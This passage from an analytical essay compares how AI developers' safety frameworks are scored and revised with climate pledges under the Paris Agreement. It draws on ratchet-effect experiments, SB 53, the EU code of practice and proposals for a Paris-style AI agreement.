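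Results also depend on who does the scoring. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct more broadly, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection.

The "peer ceiling" used by Stelling and colleagues is a rough substitute for the treaty's "highest possible ambition". A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment comes from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders. They note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out their commitments, so part of the ceiling may consist of promises that were easy to make.

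A code of practice backed by law has more authority than a research team's checklist. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that later work could align their criteria with the code's.

As a benchmark, though, the code sets a minimum, as the SBTi's approval does, so a developer well above it could weaken its framework considerably and still pass. Developers can also write separate documents to comply with the law. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI did something similar the following May. A scorer who tested only the legal documents would miss the promises that go beyond the law.

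SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, provides no outside benchmark on this point. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates the framework it wrote for itself, although Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation.

### Promises without a target year

A climate pledge has a target year, and the treaty calls for new pledges every five years. Safety frameworks tie their commitments to capabilities instead of years, and developers revise them whenever they like. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. A scorer therefore can't use the climate method of comparing yearly rates between one target year and the next.

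Models also improve between versions of a framework, so the same wording can come to require more or less. A promise to apply strong security to any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon requires nothing while no model can do so, and a great deal once one can. Google DeepMind's comparison with "widely available" models requires less over time, because those models keep improving.

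The emissions limit under India's intensity target also changes with GDP, without anyone editing the target, but economists can forecast India's growth within a fairly narrow range. Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do are much less settled.

xAI's framework shows why dates matter. Its February 2025 draft set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The August version left the thresholds out. Comparing the two texts would reveal the deletion, but not that it came about a month after the release of a model that had exceeded the thresholds. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but it makes the deletion more serious.

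A scorer should therefore reassess a framework whenever the developer edits the text or releases an important model. This will miss models that the developer uses only internally, unless the developer reports on them.

### Does a rule against weakening make first promises timid?

Every rule in the earlier cases counts a weakened pledge against the pledger. A pledger who expects this has a reason to promise little at the start. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) traces the idea to a 1957 study of managers in centrally planned economies, where good output one year meant a higher target the next.

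They also cite evidence from ordinary markets. Workers in laboratory studies of piece-rate pay held back their output when they expected a good result to lower the rate. In Japan, a regulation required televisions sold in a future year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best one sold in a base year, and manufacturers kept efficiency down so they could keep selling less efficient models. The Japanese case is the closest to AI because the companies' own best performance set the later standard.

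Gallier and Sturm then tested the effect on cooperation. They put 340 participants into groups of four and gave each person 100 tokens in each of five periods. Participants could keep their tokens or pay them into a fund that benefited the whole group. A selfish player would pay in 15 tokens per period, while the group would do best if everyone paid in 90. In some groups, people could change their payments freely. In others, nobody could pay less than in the previous period, and in others still, everybody had to pay more each period. The table shows cooperation on a scale from 0% (the selfish payment) to 100% (the best payment for the group).

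| | Free to change | Never lower | Always higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 49% | 11% | 10% |
| Last period | 29% | 32% | 30% |
| All five periods | 40% | 22% | 20% |

The two restrictions resemble Mayer's distinction between avoiding regression and making progress, and they had almost the same effect. Just banning players from reducing their payments was enough to make them cautious, although standard theory predicted that neither rule would change the total. Gallier and Sturm attribute this caution to fear of exploitation, because a player who starts generously can't cut back when the others pay little. Players repeated the game several times, and under both restrictions those who had paid more than the rest of their group cooperated significantly less in the next game. Players who were free to change their payments showed no such effect.

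*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) reports a milder result from a later experiment, which used a simpler game with 368 participants. Groups that could never lower their contributions started at 20.9 tokens, against 46.4 in groups that could. By the last round, the restricted groups were contributing 35.6 tokens, while the others had fallen to 11.1. Over the whole game, the difference was not significant (28.7 against 31.5). Both experiments therefore support the claim that a no-retreat rule makes people start low, but only the earlier one supports the claim that it does harm overall.

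Timing may matter differently for AI. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so avoiding a tonne early is worth at least as much as avoiding one late. Safety commitments may be worth more later, when models can do more damage, so a rule that leads to a weak start but a stronger finish could be worthwhile. This argument needs caution because the players knew the game would end after five rounds, and no developer knows how many rounds it will get.

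Two older experiments that Gallier and Sturm review, from 1992 and 2001, found that upward-only pledges raised cooperation. Participants could revise their pledges continuously, and only the final figure in each period counted, so they could raise a pledge a little, watch how the others responded, and raise it again. The 2024 experiment also points to these gradual increases as the explanation. When participants made five small payments per round instead of one large one, contributions roughly doubled, to 59.5 tokens in the free groups and 58.4 under the no-retreat rule.

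Frequent revisions to AI frameworks are therefore not a problem in themselves. But participants in the experiment could not take back their small payments within a round, whereas AI companies both strengthen and weaken their frameworks.

A shared minimum may also help. In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) added a minimum contribution for every player to the no-retreat rule. The rule worked better only when the minimum was binding. This favours setting a legal minimum for all AI developers before asking any of them to follow a no-retreat rule.

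All these ratchets applied to money that people paid, while Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement applies to promises. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied non-binding promises in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. Groups of five chose a collective target, then each player pledged an amount and later paid. In some groups, the players also graded one another from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). Average pledges fell short of the targets, and average payments fell short of the pledges. Grading raised targets and pledges but had little effect on payments. The largest gain in payments, 19%, came when players graded one another at the end, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

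Players' grades also depended on when they gave them. Before anyone had paid, larger pledges earned better grades. Afterwards, players marked down people who had pledged a lot, because those people often failed to pay it. Like the early graders, a scorer who reads only the text of a safety framework doesn't know whether the developer will keep its commitments.

People have little reason to make timid promises when breaking a promise has few consequences. The ratchet effect should therefore be strongest where promises are binding, and SB 53's fines for developers that violate their own frameworks may give them more reason to be cautious about what they promise than any scorecard does. Developers would probably respond by writing vaguer frameworks, since vague promises are hard to break.

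First-round climate pledges are weak evidence of the ratchet effect. Gallier and colleagues note that the initial Paris commitments fell substantially short of the treaty's goal, as the ratchet effect predicts. But Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the pledges after the 2009 Copenhagen conference also fell far short, even though Copenhagen had no progression clause, and free-riding explains both shortfalls. The pledges of some individual countries are more suggestive. In 2020 Mexico called a 22% emissions cut its highest possible ambition, then promised 35% two years later. India set a 2035 target that its policies were due to reach by 2030. Both governments apparently pledged less than they could deliver, though ordinary caution about missing a target would have led to the same pledges.

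Companies do not seem to have held back in their early AI frameworks. Anthropic's first framework included a rule to stop, which it later removed, but it wrote that rule before anyone was tracking whether frameworks got weaker. A norm against weakening, if adopted now, would mainly affect companies that have yet to write a framework. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks, and others, such as DeepSeek, had never signed. A score that penalized only weakening would give these companies another reason not to publish.

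### Letting a pledger retreat if it explains why

The best reply to the incentive argument is to let pledgers retreat if they explain why. A developer could then promise more at the start, knowing it could withdraw a commitment if it proved mistaken or careless rivals were exploiting it. This would remove much of the fear that held back the players in the experiments.

Neither ratchet experiment tested a norm that allows retreat if it is explained, but their results suggest that retreat should not be too easy. When players could cut their payments without giving a reason, payments fell from 46.4 tokens to 11.1 in five rounds. A norm that accepted any explanation would be close to having no norm.

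Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's long public reasoning for version 3.0 of its framework as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks openly. Yet by Zhu's strict test, Anthropic did not identify most of the material changes in that account. A useful explanation would include each changed commitment, whether it became stronger or weaker, and the reason. As with BP, the reason would not affect whether a change counts as stronger or weaker.

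Climate and AI rules already require some explanation.

| | Paris Agreement | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | With each new pledge | After a material change to the framework | With each update |
| What the author must provide | Details of the target and its own case that the pledge is fair and ambitious | A justification, within thirty days | A changelog |
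| Who receives it | Other governments and the public | The public | The EU AI Office |

The Paris rules ask each government to explain how its pledge represents progression, which gives governments a strong incentive to find some measure on which it does. A government that wanted to admit and defend a weaker pledge would have no obvious place to do so. SB 53 comes closer to letting developers weaken their frameworks if they explain why, because a developer must justify any material change, whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

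However, a developer may publish its reasons up to thirty days after a change, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. It also makes the first judgement about which changes are material, and it can justify a revision as a whole without listing what changed. The EU's changelog must describe how and why the framework changed, which is closer to what a scorer needs, but this would not help outside trackers if only the regulator can read the changelog.

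The treaty's Katowice list sets a common form for the information that accompanies pledges, and the AI rules have no equivalent. A similar list for AI could require developers to state the tests behind each threshold, the baseline for comparison and the date from which a change applies. With such a list, it would have been immediately clear that Google DeepMind had not given a base period.

### Proposals for a Paris Agreement on AI

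Several writers want an AI agreement based on the Paris Agreement. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations) for a framework of voluntary commitments, regular updates and mutual pressure. It would include common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and independent testing of dangerous systems. She would add verification modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, because countries that distrust one another need more than promises. She also wants political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments, which the Paris Agreement lacks.

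*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* proposes a looser arrangement, with separate rules for different domains, introduced in phases, and allowances for developing countries. Its premise is that imposed goals drive countries away while complete freedom produces few results. *Governing the Unprecedented* reports that a United Nations University institute also thinks AI governance can learn from the mechanisms built for climate action.

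These proposals disagree about enforcement, and climate history offers some support for each side. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris*, which compares the AI summits with the climate conferences, notes that the Kyoto Protocol had binding targets and still failed, partly because the United States never ratified it. Browne (2025), in *The Paris Agreement’s weakness is also its strength*, argues that countries have stayed in the Paris Agreement because it lacks enforcement. She considers the treaty to be working as long as countries submit their plans on time and make each one more ambitious than the last. The 2035 round, with its missed deadlines and India's slower pace, has trouble meeting that standard.

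The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, last updated in February 2025, is more doubtful about the analogy, although it ends by hoping for some broad agreement. Its main reason is that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions, because each fears that the other would gain. It also finds that voluntary climate pledges let countries promise too little, or promise the infeasible, since they expect no penalty. It reports that most experts who compare the two fields would rather create a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than a treaty. Starting with a scientific body makes sense for scoring, because climate trackers could not test pledges against 1.5°C until scientists had worked out emissions pathways.

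The Paris design accepts weak first pledges because later rounds can strengthen them, but an AI developer that starts with weak rules might have no chance to correct them afterwards. Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, and that capabilities may arrive before adequate safeguards exist.

Having fewer participants makes reciprocal cooperation easier for AI companies than for countries. Gallier and colleagues doubt that countries can build such cooperation in a large and varied group, and suggest starting with a smaller club. Nearly 200 countries make climate pledges, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so each can watch what the others promise and respond.
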